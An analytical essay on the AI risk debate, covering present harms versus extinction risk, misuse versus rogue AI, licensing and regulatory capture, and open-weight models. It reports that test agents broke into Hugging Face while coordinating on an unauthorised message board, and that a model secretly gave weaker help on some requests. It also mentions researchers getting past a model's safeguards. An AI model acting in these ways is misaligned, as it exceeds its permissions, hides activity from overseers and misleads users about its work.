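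They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI soared in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. On legislation, they cite California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Even if all four effects were real, more investment could pay for work on both kinds of risk. They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported", though they allow that there may be some trade-offs.

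One of the seven authors, Uuk, has an interest in that verdict, since his employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on extreme risks. A bigger problem is that the premises don't include finite attention, the mechanism Richards and colleagues proposed. Swoboda and colleagues reply only briefly that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and they rely heavily on Grunewald for evidence.

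Grunewald's data on funding and policy are a useful record of 2023. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Since grants take months to arrange, Grunewald concluded only that the worst and most immediate effects on funding were implausible. On policy, he gave most weight to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks.

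At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted the following month, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme risks. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Grunewald thought this a reasonable division of labour but counted the summit as some evidence that attention to extreme risks crowds out attention to present harms.

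*The AI Race Isn't Real* recounts that Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after taking office in 2025, and that six months later his administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks. Present harms became a lower priority because the administration wanted fewer obstacles to AI development and a lead over China, not because it feared extinction. Rescinding the order also removed basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies, so the administration weakened protections against both kinds of risk.

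Critics can still argue that talk of extinction changes what institutions regard as the problem. A government that thinks of AI mainly as a danger to be contained will hire certain experts, fund certain tests and invite certain people to meetings, and may never consider other complaints. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares this to criminal justice, where many reformers could do little more than ask for fair procedures within a system they wanted to challenge. Activists who object to how AI companies extract data and labour might likewise be able to demand only audits and evaluations. If so, critics could lose influence even as public attention to AI's harms increased, and neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor Grunewald's search data would show it.

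The British government has provided the closest thing to an example. It launched an AI Safety Institute around the time of the 2023 summit. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This put one of the critics' central concerns outside the remit of Britain's main body of technical experts on AI risk. But the government justified the change on grounds of national security and economic growth, not extinction. It also gave the institute new work on crime, including the present harm of AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

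## Who controls AI: misuse, concentrated power and open models

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan claim that rogue humans are likely to do harm much earlier than a rogue AI, but they don't argue for it. The best argument is probably that an AI helping people do harm can be less capable than one doing the same harm alone. The people already have a motive, money and hands, so the AI only has to supply the skill they lack.

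The reasoning works well for fraud and hacking, which plenty of people already want to commit, but less well for extinction, because hardly anyone wants to kill everybody. A rogue AI, by contrast, might do so in pursuit of some other goal. A person could still cause a catastrophe by accident, for example with an engineered virus that spread further than intended. But Soroush Pour points out that the signatories also took extinction caused by malicious people seriously.

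### The human frailty argument

Swoboda and colleagues examine a more ambitious version of the claim, the argument from human frailty. They reconstructed it, like the checkpoints argument, from popular writing. "Frailty" covers ignorance, poor judgement and vices such as selfishness and recklessness in the people who design, use or regulate AI. The argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only when people fail in one of these ways. Reducing such failings would therefore reduce the risk, and societies have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

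Swoboda and colleagues reply that societies could work on both human failings and the risk of AI takeover, unless someone shows that this would take too many resources. Finding out which human failings matter most may require research on takeover scenarios. They also doubt that every disaster requires a human failing, since several research teams could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could call the lack of coordination a failing too, but by that standard every technological accident results from human failings, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

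Lazar, Howard and Narayanan don't draw the ambitious conclusion. But they count negligent and reckless users as rogue humans, which makes their claim hard to test, as two events from the summer of 2026 illustrate. In June OpenAI reported influence operations linked to China that targeted data centre construction. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* notes that the company found "no evidence of breakout" and that most of the posts drew little or no engagement. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while coordinating on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

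The human campaign was deliberate and achieved little, while the agents did something much more alarming without a malicious person behind them. This seems to count against the claim that rogue humans come much earlier than rogue AI. But California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which would make negligent people responsible. If a developer's negligence counts as rogue human behaviour, almost any misbehaviour by an AI will support the claim.

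For ordinary harms, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan were right that deliberate misuse would come before harm from AI agents acting on their own. People were using AI for fraud and fake images well before any agent broke into a company. This is only weak evidence that catastrophic harms will come in the same order. The distinction also matters in practice, because filters designed to detect malicious users can't stop an agent from causing harm its user didn't intend.

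### Who gains from rules against rogue AI

Licensing could strengthen the leading companies even if everyone involved meant well. A newcomer would have to wait for approval and pay for tests and lawyers before earning anything, while established companies could spread those costs over millions of customers. Officials would also depend on the companies for technical knowledge, which makes them more likely to end up serving the industry they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. Howard (2023) adds in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that the licensing board would itself become dangerously powerful, because it would decide who may build the world's most powerful technology.

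He also cites Narayanan and Kapoor's list of the dangers that would arise if only a handful of companies could build the best models. For example, a single security flaw could affect everyone who relies on the same model, and those companies would decide what speech is acceptable.

Pour rejects the suggestion that the signatories acted for profit or power. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had spent decades advancing AI and had little to gain by calling for limits on it. Hinton had left a well-paid job at Google to speak freely. Pour also finds it odd that a chief executive would promote a product by warning that it could wipe out humanity. He notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote about the risk in his doctoral thesis, long before he had a leading company to protect. Swoboda and colleagues similarly note that companies in other industries, such as tobacco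 and energy, played down the dangers of their products.

This is a good answer to the line about Prometheans and firefighters, which does question motives, but a weaker one to the rest of the argument. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan aimed their criticism at the industry leaders among the signatories, and their main concern was what the proposed rules would do. Hinton could be sincere and still support a rule that happened to protect Google from competition.

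Companies' responses to proposed binding rules are better evidence than guesses about what they were thinking in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill on the safety of the most advanced models. Anthropic had endorsed a stricter version weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The stricter version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results, and it let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI's preferred version had none of these provisions. In June Transformer reported that Google, Nvidia and other companies were lobbying to override state AI regulations, and that congressional staff drafting federal AI legislation had taken an industry-funded trip to meet them.

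A company that saw strict regulation as protection from competitors should have wanted the stricter bill, so OpenAI's choice counts against a simple version of the regulatory capture argument, though it fits a subtler version quite well. Licences mainly keep rivals out, whereas outside testing and lawsuits mainly constrain companies that already have powerful models, so a leading company could reasonably want licences and resist testing and lawsuits. Anthropic's motives are harder to infer. In June it also asked for the government to have legal authority to block models that pose catastrophic risks, which a company would do whether it sincerely feared such models or wanted fewer competitors.

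### Howard's case for open models

Of the three authors, Howard made the best-known case for open models, in a July 2023 essay published six weeks after their reply to the CAIS statement. He began it as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most powerful models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

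Howard points out that a language model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can make it useful and also guarantee that no one will misuse it. A regulator who insists on that guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a controlled service, such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company that built it can still retrain the full model, study its workings and use it without restriction, and their lead grows because AI helps to build better AI.

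Everyone else who wants power then has a strong reason to get hold of a full model. Rich companies and governments can train their own (Howard puts the cost of GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million), and criminals can use bribery or blackmail to steal one, since the weights are numbers in a file, but ordinary people can do neither. To stop unauthorised training, governments would have to monitor computers everywhere, because volunteers could train a model together over the internet. Howard expects the resulting gap in power to end in violence or subservience.

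He would instead regulate what people do with AI, especially in high-risk fields such as medicine. Anyone who connected an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and in some cases pass a safety check first. The models would stay open so independent experts on cybersecurity or biological weapons could use them to find threats and prepare defences.

Howard thinks licensing becomes really dangerous if AI turns out to be the most powerful technology in history, which is the case that worries people who fear extinction. If progress stalls, he says, licensing will merely be unnecessary, perhaps with some regulatory capture that society can live with. The argument against licensing therefore doesn't depend on doubts about how powerful AI will become.

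The argument is weakest where it infers from the lack of a guarantee against misuse that complete restriction is needed. Regulators accept cars and medicines that carry some risk, and they could accept a model that was merely difficult to misuse. Controlled services can still be misused. Transformer reports that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a few hours. But this took experts, and Anthropic can fix its own service, while it could not fix copies on other people's computers.

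Events have also weakened two of Howard's supporting claims. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while their developer was testing them. Howard could call a test a kind of use, but rules for hospitals and power grids wouldn't have covered that test. He also claimed "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That figure looks far too low now that the AI Futures Project expects 2027 to bring an AI that can replace the best human researchers.

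### Whether openness helps attackers more than defenders

Howard's proposal to give everyone the most powerful models is in tension with the claim about rogue humans he made with Lazar and Narayanan. The more someone fears rogue humans, the more they need to justify giving everyone those models.

Open-source software is Howard's main precedent. Volunteers find its flaws, developers fix them, and much of the internet runs on the result. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, give four reasons why the most capable AI models may be different:

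- Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, or train the model further to give it dangerous abilities.
- Studying an open model teaches attackers about weaknesses that they would have struggled to find otherwise.
- Researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's safety flaws, and often have no simple way to fix them.
- When developers do improve a model, they can't make people switch to the new version, and malicious users have every reason to keep the old one.

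A developer can't withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Seger and colleagues accept that openness had done much more good than harm up to 2023, and they argue only that some highly capable models shouldn't be released openly, at least at first. They suggest releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors special access. Where the stakes are high enough, they want governments to enforce safety measures, possibly through licensing.

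A finding from October 2026 supports part of the essay's case. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Closed models may well be able to do the same, but their developers can at least cut off users they catch doing it.

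Howard proposes combining wide access to AI with resilience. An AI that could help someone attack infrastructure could also help its owners see that it needs protection. If benchtop DNA printers turned out to be dangerous, he writes, securing them all would be "a big job", but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar proposal in their later work on resilience.

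The argument is more convincing for software than for biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the company's July 2026 statement on open weights that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines showed, and giving everyone the model would do little to speed up factories and clinical trials. Amodei has a commercial interest in caution about open models, but this argument doesn't depend on his motives. He also said that testing before release should settle such questions.

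In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he wouldn't fight for a ban on open weights now, although he is more troubled by the prospect of people misusing them than by an AI takeover resulting from them. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will react strongly to the first small attack. He admits that a small attack may not come first, because such attacks are so rare and AI is progressing so fast. Another problem with waiting is that a government could ban new open models after an attack but couldn't retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

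### The dispute over access in 2026

Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, was very good at AI research. In June 2026 the company began limiting how well the model would help outsiders develop frontier language models, though Anthropic's own researchers were getting such help from AI. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the limits applied to requests about topics such as training systems and AI chip design. At first Fable gave deliberately weaker help on these requests without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

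Critics across the field objected, and within two days the company apologised and made the limits visible. It did not remove them (The Next Web, 12 June 2026). Anthropic cited national security, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States.

Howard responded in a Twitter thread, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. He wrote that if a company really wanted to slow the cycle of AI improving AI, the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research but let all its competitors use it for that. He argued that the frontier would then, "by definition", stop advancing. Anthropic had done the opposite. Howard added that he didn't want a slowdown himself and would rather open the process to as many people as possible.

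His proposal would narrow the gap between Anthropic and its rivals, but it wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. A rival that used Fable to build a better model would advance the frontier itself, and would then have to stop while others overtook it. His complaint about power is much stronger. Three years earlier he had predicted that people with full access to the best models would use them to pull further ahead, and Anthropic was now reserving that use of its model for itself. He had expected regulation to cause this, but a private company did it without any licensing law. Concentration of power was therefore a real problem, but blocking regulation would not have prevented it.

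By the following month much of the industry was making Howard's case for openness. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). On 24 July companies including Meta and Google signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. OpenAI signed slightly later, and more than 270 organisations had joined by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights stop the gains from AI concentrating "in a few hands", and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that nobody can control weights after release, but say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

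Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on other companies' models, so they benefit from cheap open models. OpenAI's support was also not wholehearted. Two days before the letter, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as allies in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called a world dominated by such models "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

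Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei said in the July statement that the company had never advocated a ban, and agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt the less capable ones that start-ups and universities tend to build. If the government could also block models that failed, as Anthropic had proposed in June, developers would almost need a licence to release a model covered by the tests. The exemption would protect small developers, but not the open frontier models that matter most to Howard.

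Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's benchmark score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider for hacking, where misuse is a particular concern. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have about that long to use closed models before attackers can download something equivalent.

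These figures probably understate insiders' advantage. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Alexander adds that people who download an open model can use it but can't improve on it, because they lack a leading company's computing power. Open weights therefore spread the use of AI much more widely than the ability to build the next model, which is the advantage Howard most feared insiders would keep.
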